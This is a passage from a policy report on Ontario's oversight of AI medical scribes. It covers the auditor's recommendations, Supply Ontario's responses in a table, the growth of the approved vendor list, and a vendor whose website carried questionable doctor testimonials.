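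Falk, Crawford and Ontario's medical regulator all rely on the physician to catch errors. OntarioMD has told doctors to review every note, but the province did not require AI scribes to ask doctors to confirm that they had. Confirmation would create a record, though a tired doctor can click a button without reading. Physicians in the UCLA trial noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", which shows that review catches some errors but not how many it misses.

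Spence suggests that Ontario look at rules elsewhere. In April 2025, NHS England told health organizations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. This is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare their own compliance, so registration alone would not have caught the errors in Ontario's tests. The NHS also requires vendors to meet clinical standards for accuracy, which seems more useful.

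Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the main failure was accepting vendors' claims without independent checks. They consider this more important than the finding about hallucinations, and want it fixed before Supply Ontario buys an EMR for primary care across the province. Their priority makes sense, because a doctor can correct a wrong drug name but has no practical way to inspect a company's servers.

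Pettigrew and Longhurst urge patients to refuse AI scribes altogether. When Spence's own doctor used one, she asked the doctor to check the transcript afterwards.

### Changes since the audit

Supply Ontario rejected one of the auditor's main recommendations on scribes and accepted the others, some with qualifications.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias | Disagreed, because it considers the mandatory and scored criteria together sufficient |
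| Set minimum scores | Agreed for future AI purchases, with an emphasis on security and privacy |
| Make doctors confirm in the software that they reviewed the note | Will study whether future purchases can include this |
| Collect outside security reports every year | Agreed, and has put annual SOC 2 Type 2 reports in all current contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing | Agreed for future AI purchases |
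| Require live demonstrations | Agreed to consider them |

The annual security reports are the only clear commitment that affects products already on the list. The responses include no promise to retest those products' accuracy.

Supply Ontario's vendor list grew from 18 in December 2025 to 29 in July 2026, with all of the original 18 still on it. In January 2026, Supply Ontario (2026) invited applications from new vendors only, so existing ones did not have to compete again. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2026), set a deadline of 23 January, almost four months before the audit appeared.

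It is unclear whether the 11 newcomers faced a stricter test. The auditor had finished her fieldwork in November 2025, so Supply Ontario could have acted on her concerns early. But the wording of the selection criteria on the web page was the same in July as in December, and it did not mention a minimum accuracy score or a live demonstration.

In June, Vescera (2026) reported in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that the site for ADGScribe, one of the original vendors, carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist. ADGScribe was still on the approved list in July.
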